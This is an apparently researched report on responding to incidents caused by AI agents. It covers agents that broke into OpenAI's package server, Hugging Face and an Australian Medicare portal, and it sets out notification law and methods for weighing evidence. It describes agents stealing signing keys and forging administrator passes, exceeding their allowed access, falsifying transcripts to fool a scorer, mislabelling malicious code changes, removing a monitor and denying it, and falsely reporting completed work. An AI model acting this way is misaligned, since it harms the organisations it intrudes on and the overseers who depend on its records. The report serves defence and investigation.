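A leftover file can give other agents administrator access, as happened at OpenAI in July. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the company's package server used to sign administrator passes. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found signing-key material, and code for using it, in a part of the server's cache that anyone could read without logging in. They made a new administrator pass, and the server accepted it. These agents ran on a different unreleased model from the one that led the attack on Hugging Face, so shutting down only the model behind that attack would not have stopped them.

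OpenAI points out that the agents didn't need a permanent foothold, because they could use the stolen key to make a new pass whenever they wanted one. Nobody had tried to clean up, because OpenAI had not yet detected the theft, but deleting the accounts the agents had created would have achieved little while the key was valid. Responders should replace the key before they start searching for files, because that makes every copy of it useless, including copies that nobody finds.

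Some things that agents leave behind have no effect until someone restarts a system. On 9 July, agents replaced a trusted software image in the server's cache with their own version, so that a test machine requesting it later would have run their code. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. Restarting machines is a normal part of recovery, so a responder who did this before checking the cache could have caused a machine to run the agents' code.

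For the shop, the search might cover the following.

| Leftover | How a later agent could use it | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Files and notes | Follow them as instructions or hints | Copy them for the investigation, then delete them |
| Accounts | Log in | Compare the current accounts with those in the last clean copy |
| Keys and tokens | Gain the same access, or create new passes | Replace them and confirm that systems refuse the old ones |
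| Scheduled jobs and altered programs | Set off the same actions again | Remove the jobs and reinstall programs from a trusted source |
| The agent's stored memory | Repeat a false account of what happened | Save a copy, clear it and write new instructions by hand |

Rebuilding a machine is usually safer than cleaning it, since staff don't have to find every altered file. OpenAI rebuilt its compromised cluster, along with the database and storage behind it. But a rebuild doesn't affect outside accounts, like the one the agents used for storage, or change the model. The agents that set up the second message board on 8 July had trained while the first was open, so erasing the first board had not erased whatever the model had learned from it. OpenAI later moved the saved versions of that model family to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. The shop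 can't do that because it rents its model, but it can switch models or withhold the access the agent misused.

### Having agents repair their own incidents

A faster alternative is to have the agent do the containment and eradication itself, under rules like those in *AIR*. In one example, after the agent runs some code, a rule checks whether a sensitive file is now in an unprotected folder. If so, the agent deletes the copy and looks for others. It then abandons the original task and writes a new rule that blocks any future plan to copy system files into user folders.

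The coding, embodied and computer-use agents in the tests all used OpenAI's GPT-5. The embodied agent handled objects in a simulated environment, and the computer-use agent worked in a web browser. These totals are sums of the paper's results by category, and they count only the tasks in which the agent caused an incident.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Contained and repaired | Recurrence prevented |
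|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 567 | 542 (96%) | All 122 in the categories scored for repair | 535 (94%) |
| Embodied | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Computer-use | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

The coding agent's perfect repair score covers only 7 of 25 risk categories. The researchers didn't score repairs in the other 18, which include posting sensitive files online and deleting sensitive files, because the damage was irreversible. The paper's 98% repair rate for the computer-use agent excludes the three incidents that the agent failed to detect.

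Written repair steps helped the embodied agent. In a separate comparison, its success rate fell from 92% to 81% when it had to work out the repair itself. That is a good reason to include such steps in a recovery plan, whoever carries them out. People should check any steps that a model drafts, because some that GPT-5 wrote were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file.

The rules also prevented repeat incidents. Over three rounds of the same 100 tasks, the coding agent's incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none, with only nine preventive rules, so each rule must have covered several similar tasks. But the test counted only incidents, which would also have fallen to zero if a rule had blocked all work. In a different test, the checks raised no false alarms on 50 safe tasks for the embodied agent and 35 for the computer-use agent, though the computer-use agent completed only 8 of its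 35. Even with no false alarms in 50 tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 6%, which would be a heavy burden for an agent that runs thousands of jobs.

Speed also limits these checks. Each took 7 to 12 seconds on average and began only after the action was complete, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. For irreversible actions, access restrictions that block the first attempt are far more useful than a quick response.

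These rates don't measure how well the system would handle a concealed failure. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test sets, so they knew what to look for. The agents mostly caused harm because their instructions led them to, so they had no particular reason to hide it. An agent that misreads a database while working may also misread it when checking for damage, and an agent trying to mislead someone could report that the check had passed. A more relevant test would include damage that no rule describes, give the agent some reason to report success, and compare its answer with an independent check.

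## Telling affected parties and authorities

Stopping an agent doesn't protect an outsider whose password it has already copied. People outside the organisation may need to make their own repairs, and they can't start until someone tells them about the incident.

Responders should first tell whoever can still prevent harm. This is usually any other organisation the agent reached, which may need to replace credentials and save logs before they expire. That organisation may also hold missing evidence. OpenAI and Hugging Face, for example, connected their investigations only after one warned the other about stolen credentials. Customers should hear early if they can protect themselves, for instance by watching for fraud. The model's developer may know whether other customers have the same problem, and may hold the only copy of the agent's requests and replies that the agent could not alter.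 Regulators can often do less in the first hours, but the law may set a deadline for telling them.

### What a first notice can say

A first notice has to go out before the investigation ends, so it should show how well each statement is supported. Suppose the shop's coding agent finds a delivery company's password in an old file and uses it overnight. The shop could phone the delivery company's security desk and then send the following notice.

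| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Subject | Our AI agent used your booking system without permission on 3 December. Please replace a password today |
| Confirmed by independent records | Our network log shows 214 requests from the agent's machine to your system between 02:10 and 02:31 UTC. We cut the machine's network access at 08:40 |
| Stated in the agent's record, not yet checked | The agent used the password for our bookings account. It read delivery addresses and changed nothing |
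| Unknown | Whether it changed any bookings, copied the password elsewhere, or used your system before 3 December |
| What we ask you to do | Replace the password, save your logs from 1 November onwards, and compare our times with yours |
| Next update | By 18:00 UTC today, even if we have learned nothing new. Our duty engineer will answer the number below at any hour |

The delivery company would most like to believe that the agent changed nothing, so the shop should keep that claim separate from the confirmed facts. The shop's requests to the company make sense whether or not the claim is true. If the shop later writes that it "found no evidence" of changes, it should say which logs its staff searched and for what period, because searching the agent's transcript alone would prove very little.

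### The Medicare portal case

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and testing the agent, an experimental model, and had asked it to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure and discovered a way into the non-public part of the site. There it ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which relays the company's statement. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records. Its agents also queried three other Australian health and crime statistics services, one of them with an exposed access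 key.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) has the fullest timeline, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, at 2:42 am Australian time on 10 September.

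Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the access to the email, using the American date for the access and the Australian date for the email. In a single time zone the gap is just under 83 days. The difference of about a day is trivial here, but it would be a third of the time allowed under a 72-hour deadline. About 54 of the days passed before OpenAI made its internal record and 29 after. OpenAI has some excuse for the 54 days, because Services Australia had also failed to notice the break-in, but the 29 days are much harder to defend.

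There was a further delay after the email arrived. OpenAI had sent it to a public address for security tips, which attracted hoaxes and was checked by staff once a day. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. OpenAI could have phoned, or written to people it already knew. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the notice. A recovery plan should therefore require the sender to get a reply from a person, and should also cover incoming notices. Any message claiming that someone has entered a system should go straight to the on-call engineer.

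The email's wording didn't help, because it described a "security vulnerability", as a researcher would when reporting a flaw in someone else's software. OpenAI has an *outbound coordinated disclosure policy* for such reports, but the victim of a break-in needs to know what the intruder took as well as how to fix the flaw. The email said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the company's public statement of 28 September said the model had retrieved some. OpenAI may have learned this after sending the email, and it may have told the agency privately, but anyone relying on the email alone had no reason to replace those credentials for 18 days. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) relays a Guardian report that OpenAI used AI to help write the email. Nobody has linked that to the discrepancy, but it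 is a reason for a person to check every sentence of a notice against the logs.

At a parliamentary hearing reported on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and described new controls, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The committee then advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

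On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, without publishing the review. The relevant recommendation asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no duty and sets no start date, so headlines that Australia "will require" reporting slightly overstate it. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has promised mandatory rules and a regulator that can impose significant penalties, in legislation planned for 2027. HeadTopics reports that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for the Medicare breach, and that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

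### What the law requires in December 2026

AI-specific reporting rules already apply in the EU and California to developers of the most capable models. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. The EU's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, will have little practical effect before December 2027.

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
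|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers (the companies that put a system on the market) of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Not in practice |
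| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | The same harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days in the code, with 5 for cybersecurity breaches | Yes, though the code binds only companies that signed it |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
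| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Much the same incidents | 72 hours after learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it | No |

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the EU's high-risk rules, most of which were due in August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 is outside the postponed chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, which that chapter defines. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

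SB 53's reporting triggers are narrow. Three of the four require actual harm: death or injury caused by unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury caused by a developer losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth trigger is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. This deception counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

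The Medicare break-in would probably not have met any of these tests. Nobody was hurt, the data were mostly aggregate statistics, and the harm fell outside the EU. Even if it had, the report would have gone to an authority in California, New York or Europe. None of the four rules requires a developer to tell the organisation its agent broke into, which is a serious gap because that organisation is the one most able to limit the damage.

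For an ordinary organisation that uses agents, older laws matter more. If the shop operates in the EU, the accidental alteration or disclosure of personal data counts as a breach under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An agent can cause a breach without any attacker, for example by attaching 200 addresses to the wrong customers and so sending their parcels to strangers. The shop must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk to the customers is high, the shop generally has to tell them too.

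### When the deadline starts if the failure was concealed

A notification deadline could run from the failure itself, from the first alert, or from when people recognise what happened. These times are nearly the same for an open failure, such as a website going down, but can be months apart if the failure is concealed. Here is how a 72-hour deadline would have worked for the agents' takeover of OpenAI's package server and for the Medicare case.

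| Deadline runs from | Package server | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The failure | 26 June, so due 29 June | 18 June, so due 21 June |
| The first alert | 27 June, so due 30 June | No known alert |
| Recognition | 5 July, so due 8 July | 12 August at the latest, so due 15 August |

A company can't meet a reporting deadline that runs from the failure if nobody knows the failure happened. Starting the deadline at the first alert would flood regulators with reports, because most alerts turn out to be harmless. Similarly, according to OpenAI's documentation for *Misalignment monitoring*, its flags need review and don't establish that the agent disobeyed its instructions. Starting the deadline when the company recognizes the failure is workable, but it rewards a company for investigating slowly or never quite reaching a conclusion.

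New York's "reasonable belief" test is a good compromise. Under it, OpenAI's time to report the package server incident would arguably have started on 27 June, when responders traced the port sweep to agents trying to get into the network. European data protection authorities similarly interpret "aware" as having a reasonable degree of certainty that a breach has occurred, and they allow a short investigation first.

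Under Australian financial law, a firm that has spent more than 30 days investigating a possible breach of certain duties must tell the regulator, whatever it has found, so it cannot delay reporting by prolonging the investigation. Mondaq's *Warning To Financial Services Licensees* reports that in June 2026 a court ordered the pension company Mercer Superannuation to pay A$10.3 million, partly because its systems could not identify when an investigation had begun, and it missed the reporting deadline for at least eight investigations. A similar rule for AI agents could use a much shorter period, perhaps a week. It would also require organisations to record when each alert arrived and who first looked at it, which investigators need to know anyway.

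An agent's transcript may describe a failure as soon as it happens. Treating an unread transcript as the company's knowledge would be strange, because the company would then know about every recorded failure immediately. But a company that stores transcripts and never searches them has a weaker excuse for not knowing after three months than after three days.

### Is a misreport itself reportable?

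An AI agent's false statement is usually not reportable by itself. Under the EU AI Act, it matters only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the listed harms. For example, if an agent at a power company wrongly says that a backup controller works, and engineers who rely on it cause a serious and irreversible failure of the grid, the false statement is part of a serious incident. It is not reportable if an engineer checks the controller first and prevents the failure.

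SB 53's fourth trigger comes closest to covering a false report that causes no further harm. Replit's false claim about the rollback would not qualify, because it misled a customer and had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agent that removed a monitor in October and then denied doing so is a harder case, because it misled its developer during real work. A regulator would still have to show that the agent was deceptive rather than mistaken, and that the incident revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

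Australia's proposal is broader because it covers "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents, and a related recommendation covers near misses. Taken literally, it could require a report every time an agent falsely claims to have finished a task, and METR found such behaviour routine on hard tasks. A more useful rule would require individual reports when an agent misleads people about safeguards, backups or access to someone else's system, and periodic totals for the rest. The totals would also supply information that the voluntary disclosures lack. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports OpenAI's warning that its six misalignment reports in September did not show how often misalignment occurs.

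### What contracts should settle beforehand

Most organisations rent their models, often through a second company that sells the agent software, so a reporting deadline can pass while the companies notify one another. If the deployer (the organisation using the system), the software vendor and the model's developer each take 72 hours to pass on a warning, nine days go by before a regulator hears of it. That is more than half of the EU AI Act's 15-day limit for high-risk systems, which can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The Act also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the provider immediately.

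A contract between the shop and its vendor should therefore include at least these terms:

- **Notice in both directions.** Each side tells the other within 24 hours of reasonably suspecting an incident, through a contact that someone answers at night. The vendor also warns the shop about serious failures of the same model version at other customers.
- **A definition that includes misreports.** An agent's false statement about a deletion, a backup or a safeguard counts as an incident even if nobody has broken in.
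- **Preservation on request.** The vendor stops routine deletion of the relevant logs as soon as the shop asks, and confirms this in writing. It passes the request to the model's developer.
- **Access to logs.** The shop and any independent investigator it appoints can get the vendor's copies of requests, replies, tool calls and version changes within a fixed time, with other customers' data removed.
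- **Freedom to disclose.** No confidentiality clause stops either side from warning an affected organisation or a regulator.

The vendor will reasonably resist handing over its system prompts and internal reasoning data. The parties could agree to let an independent investigator inspect these without giving the customer a copy. A small customer may have no power to negotiate these terms, but it can compare vendors' standard terms and keep its own logs. It should also ask how soon the vendor will answer a question about backups, given how long Crane had to wait.

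### Early notice, error and legal exposure

An early notice will sometimes be wrong. It may cause needless alarm, and a court may later treat it as an admission. Mercer's penalty also covered five materially false or misleading reports, none of them deliberately misleading. One put the number of affected clients at about 50 when the company's own database listed 231. That error is a reason to check figures more than a reason to delay notice. A company that takes its figures from an agent's summary runs the same risk. It would have been accurate to write "At least 50, according to the agent's record; we have not yet checked the database", but it would have been better to check the database first.

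The law already allows for some uncertainty. The EU Act lets a provider file an incomplete first report and complete it later. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith. Australia is considering protections for companies that promptly disclose incidents and near misses. It is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent a model from doing harm, which could make lawyers more reluctant to let anyone report. According to Bot Mutiny, the AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that fines are too small to deter such rich companies. He may be right, but a criminal penalty would work better if the law also clearly protected companies that report promptly and treated those that withhold reports more harshly.

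Separating private notice from publication removes much of the conflict. Publishing the details of an open flaw invites attackers to use it, which is a good reason to wait, but that reason doesn't apply to a private call to the owner. OpenAI's framework for publishing misalignment cases, introduced on 16 September, has targets of six business days for simple cases and 12 for those needing a minor investigation, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Cases that affect outsiders go on a slower track with no fixed timetable. That is defensible for publication, but these cases need the shortest deadline for private notice.

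The rule for stopping an agent also applies to notifying others. Replacing a password may take the delivery company an hour, while a stolen password could expose every address the company holds, so even a small chance of theft justifies calling the company. A public announcement to all the shop's customers does more harm if it is wrong, and can usually wait for an independent check. When the facts change, the shop should send a dated correction that identifies the earlier statement, so that nobody keeps acting on the old version.

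## Finding the cause when the evidence may be false

The shop's notice to the delivery company listed facts confirmed by independent records separately from claims in the agent's record. Investigators looking for the cause of an incident need to make the same distinction for every piece of evidence. If a false entry gets into their timeline early, they will tend to interpret the rest of the evidence to fit it.

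### Ranking the evidence

A record's value depends mainly on whether the agent could have changed it before someone made a copy.

| Rank | Evidence | Could the agent have altered it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records kept by another organisation, such as a storage provider or a payment company | Only by breaking in there, or with an account that has rights over those records |
| 2 | Logs from the organisation's own database, network and operating systems | Only with administrator rights |
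| 3 | The present state of the system, as an independent check finds it | Yes, until someone cut off its write access |
| 4 | Commands and results in the transcript | Yes, if it could interfere with the software that runs its commands or records them |
| 5 | The agent's reasoning, closing message and later explanations | It wrote them |

An independent check is the best evidence of whether the data are intact now, but it ranks third here because it reveals much less about how they reached that state.

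The ranking covers only the risk of tampering, not accuracy. An outside log can have gaps, and an agent's closing message is often right. A record's rank can also fall when the agent gains more access. If an agent gains administrator rights on Friday, a copy of the database log made on Thursday is still good evidence, but one made on Saturday is little better than the transcript. Investigators should note the time of each copy and what the agent could access then.

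They should then build a timeline from the top two ranks before anyone reads the agent's account, because that account can change how people and models judge everything else. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes Anthropic's later assessment of the break-ins by Claude models, which by then numbered four. One monitor flagged 1% of actions when it could read the model's chain of thought, and about 50% when it couldn't. A model's reasoning can therefore strongly sway a monitor's verdict, but the figures don't prove that the monitor was more accurate without it, because they don't show how many harmless actions it would flag.

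Next, investigators compare the transcript with the timeline and mark each of the agent's claims as confirmed, contradicted or unsupported. Unsupported claims need the most care, even when the agent's other claims have checked out. An agent that misreports one thing may report everything around it correctly, as Replit's did.

### A backup that nobody received

Suppose the shop's coding agent backs up the customer database one night and then updates it. The update damages some records, and staff want the backup. They collect these entries.

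| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00 the evening before | Storage provider's log | Last backup file received |
| 01:30 to 02:30 | Network log | No connection to any outside storage service |
| 02:01 | Database server's log | The agent's account reads the whole customer table |
| 02:02 | Transcript | The backup program returns "Backup complete: 20,000 records" |
| 02:03 | Transcript | The agent writes that the backup is safely stored |
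| 02:05 | Database server's log | The update begins |

The provider's log contradicts the agent's message, for which there are several possible explanations. Before looking further, staff should write down each explanation and what they would expect to find if it were true.

| Explanation | What staff should find if it is true |
|---|---|
| The provider's log is incomplete | The backup file is in storage after all |
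| The agent used the wrong storage account | Traffic to an outside storage service |
| The program saved the copy on the agent's own machine | A file of 20,000 records on that machine |
| The agent never ran the backup, and the recorded result is false | No sign of the backup program in the operating system's log |

The network log makes it less likely that the provider's log is missing an entry or that the copy went to the wrong account. The database read at 02:01 is consistent with a copy on the agent's machine, though the agent could have read the table for another reason. Staff then find a record of the backup program in the operating system's log and the copy itself on the agent's machine. Someone had left the storage address blank, so the program saved the copy locally and reported success.

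The agent's message was a misreport, probably an innocent one, and the backup exists. If staff had assumed that the agent was lying, they might have rebuilt its machine, normally a sensible step, and destroyed the only copy from that night. They might also have replaced the agent and left the faulty program in place. It is still unclear whether the program warned that the copy was only local. If it did, and the agent saw the warning and left it out, concealment would be a more serious possibility.

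### Testing explanations that involve the agent's aims

Investigators can rarely establish from logs what an agent was trying to do. They can learn more by changing the suspected cause and running the agent again. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a model that appeared to resist being shut down. The model was confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown as instructed, and the behaviour disappeared once the instructions made clear which came first. In a test by Singh, Gemini 3 Pro was explicitly told to use only one tool. After that tool was corrupted, the model broke the rule, which looked like deliberate deception. This behaviour also disappeared when the model was told what to do if the tool failed.

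Results like these show that unclear instructions contributed to the behaviour, but it can still cause harm because users will go on giving agents unclear instructions. Investigators also can't dismiss misbehaviour just because the model realised it was in a test. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* also cites a finding by Lindner and colleagues that Gemini models sometimes recognised a test for a particular kind of misbehaviour and then chose to misbehave.

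### The METR and Redwood investigation

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, faced these problems when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 30 July and 16 August. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. Because the transcripts and the board recorded the same events separately, the investigators could check one against the other.

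The investigators used the board to check whether they had all the relevant transcripts. They picked messages from it at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one, a method METR calls message tracing. On the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Their sample included 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 such messages and traced 25% of them, so most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts.

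OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of them. This time, they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that posted them, identified the probable author of another six, and failed to place one. METR concludes that agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample supports this reasonably well, since a result this good would occur only about 4% of the time if the true share were 95%. But many transcripts had gaps or ended early, so METR estimates that they record only a little over 90% of the activity.

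The larger set changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this. If OpenAI had held the investigators to the two days planned, their report would not have mentioned the falsification.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time from outside, for example from a web server's reply, and estimated the times in between. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The resulting timeline is accurate enough to show the phases of the attack, but not always which of two agents acted first.

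### Falsified transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained false records of tool calls. The search that produced this count missed several cases that the investigators noticed in other ways. Every case that METR found was a small test and easy to spot. In one, a harmless command appears to return a word that it could not have produced.

The agents' reasoning points to a consistent motive. They had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving their tasks, and they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about manipulating their transcripts always aimed to fool this scorer rather than people. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

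This was still deliberate concealment, because the agents aimed to mislead an automated check. It is only slightly reassuring that they targeted a check rather than a person, since a false record can mislead any responder who relies on it. Elsewhere in the attack, agents wrote harmless-looking descriptions of malicious changes to Hugging Face's code, which a person might have read. METR found few examples of agents reasoning about deceiving people, and none were strong, but it warns that its searches could have missed clearer ones.

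Some agents also tried to delete or rewrite earlier entries, but the investigators saw no attempt succeed during the period they studied. The transcripts did not come from the log files that agents could edit.

### Can METR's and OpenAI's findings both be true?

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. But METR says that agents altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. METR sent OpenAI a draft containing its findings a week before both reports came out, so OpenAI probably knew about the altered results. METR didn't see OpenAI's report in advance and could not respond to it.

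Perhaps OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different set of logs. METR guesses that a model checking for cheating would have read the same transcripts METR had. That would make this explanation less likely, but METR didn't examine how the logging worked.

The two statements are also consistent if OpenAI meant only that nobody changed the logs after the system wrote them. An agent could make a command return a false result, and the log would store that result. A hash chain would not reveal that the result was false. On this reading, OpenAI's statement is accurate but less reassuring than it sounds, because a monitor reading the log would still have seen false information.

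The damage was probably limited in either case. The agents had to prepare each falsification, and the transcript recorded the preparations, so a monitor that read the whole transcript could have noticed them. But a responder who searches the transcript for one command and reads only its result would miss them. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing which record its monitors read and whether any of the 96 cases appear in it.

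### Late copies and a locked model

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the computers that hosted the board, so they could have deleted or edited messages before OpenAI copied them. METR thinks this is unlikely because it saw agents try to delete messages and fail, and because they had little reason to do so. But METR had no transcripts from 19 July, so it could not check.

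Message tracing doesn't solve the problem of deleted messages, because it starts from messages that survived. To test for deletions, an investigator has to start with messages that agents posted according to their transcripts and look for them on the board. The investigators assembled a list of messages from the transcripts for another purpose and counted about 110,000, far more than the board held. They attribute the excess mostly to messages that agents tried and failed to post, and partly to duplicates. That is plausible, but the totals don't show whether deletions account for some of the excess. Looking up a few hundred of the listed messages on the board would have given a better answer.

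The investigators also couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable way to contain the model, but it ruled out the most informative experiments, such as giving it a solvable task or telling it nobody would check its transcript. A recovery plan can allow both containment and experiments by having the organisation keep a sealed copy of the model, require two people from different teams to release it, and let investigators run it on machines with no network connection.

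### Runs that don't repeat

Even with the model available, nobody could reproduce an attack that arose from exchanges among about 1,200 agents, but investigators can still rerun small parts of an incident under different conditions.

Suppose the shop suspects that its agent falsely reports success because error messages don't reach it. On a test copy of the database, staff run the same job 100 times with the messages blocked and 100 times with them restored. If the agent misreports 30 times with the messages blocked and twice with them restored, the missing messages explain most of the problem, though the two remaining cases need another explanation. If the counts are 30 and 28, staff should look for a different cause.

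OpenAI made a comparison of this kind after the attack. It built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered. The test also measures only one model's behaviour and can't reproduce the influence of hundreds of others.

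### Why an agent's explanation may be untrue

Asking the agent what happened is quick and can give investigators something to check, but the agent's answer may be false even if it isn't trying to deceive them. In the July attack, some agents lost part of their memory when the system reset their software containers. METR found one that came across messages it had written and reasoned that it didn't remember sending them. If asked whether it had posted them, that agent might have wrongly said no.

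An agent can also act on a mistaken belief. The agents that falsified their transcripts gave a clear and probably sincere reason, but the scorer they described did not exist. Their reasoning is good evidence of what they were responding to, but not of how OpenAI graded them. An investigator who believed their description would have recommended repairing a scorer that OpenAI wasn't using.

noze reports that Anthropic has reclassified the Claude incidents after finding that the model's reasoning was biased. Claude believed it was in a simulation, which makes the break-ins look like an honest mistake. But a model that tends to reach whatever conclusion lets it continue can produce a sincere-looking explanation every time, so investigators need to test whether its belief changes with the evidence. For example, they could show it increasingly strong signs that a system is real and record when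 it stops.

Explanations of motive are the hardest to verify. OpenAI concludes that its agents attacked Hugging Face to find the test's solutions, but METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR had a model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The model classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or transcripts as the main motive for about 30. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to separate and that it had no time to check the classifications in detail.

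The disagreement would matter if OpenAI could make only one repair, because hiding the solutions would do little about agents that wanted to study the scorer, and hiding the scorer better would do little about agents that wanted the solutions. But some repairs, such as removing impossible tasks and closing the route to the internet, would help whichever motive was stronger. When investigators can't decide between two explanations, they should start with repairs that work under both.

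### AI as investigator

METR used AI for most of its analysis. It ran large groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that read transcripts, searched for particular behaviour and wrote summaries. OpenAI provided the computing, worth roughly $400,000, for free. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), so three people could not have read them in six days, or even in a year.

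The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One left out a large amount of data while drafting a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting people returned ten results, of which only three to six were real. The agents also wrote more than a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

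More worryingly, the analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. One described an agent that had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a misleading label, but never made clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. Both analysis agents were copies of the same model, so the second review was not an independent opinion.

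GPT-5.6 Sol had also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis, but say they might have missed them. Using a model from another developer would have reduced this risk but not removed it, because models from different developers can share blind spots.

Staff can test an AI investigator the same way they test a monitor, by planting false records in copies of the transcripts. If it finds 12 of 20 planted records, it is catching about 60%. If it also finds 96 real cases, the true total is probably around 160, provided the planted cases are as hard to spot as the real ones. The AI should also give the exact location of every entry it relies on, so that a person can read a random selection with the surrounding text.

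Investigators may also find that a model refuses to do the work, as Hugging Face did. The safety filters on GPT-5.6 Sol hindered METR's work until OpenAI supplied a version without them. Hugging Face could switch to another model, but METR depended on the company it was investigating to make its main tool usable.

### AI as first responder

There is a good case for letting AI start work on an incident before any person does. It can begin within seconds, even on a weekend, and search many logs at once, which saved Hugging Face days of work.

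The main objection to having an AI handle incidents is that a person has to take over the ones it gets wrong. Someone who takes over halfway has to understand the original failure, whatever the AI has changed and the theory it was working from, with less time left. These will tend to be the hardest incidents, and if the AI handles all the easy ones, the staff who take over will also be out of practice.

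Whether the help is worth having depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose a correct diagnosis saves 20 minutes and a wrong one costs 60, because staff follow it before they give up on it. If p is the share of correct diagnoses, the AI saves time on average when

20p > 60(1 − p)

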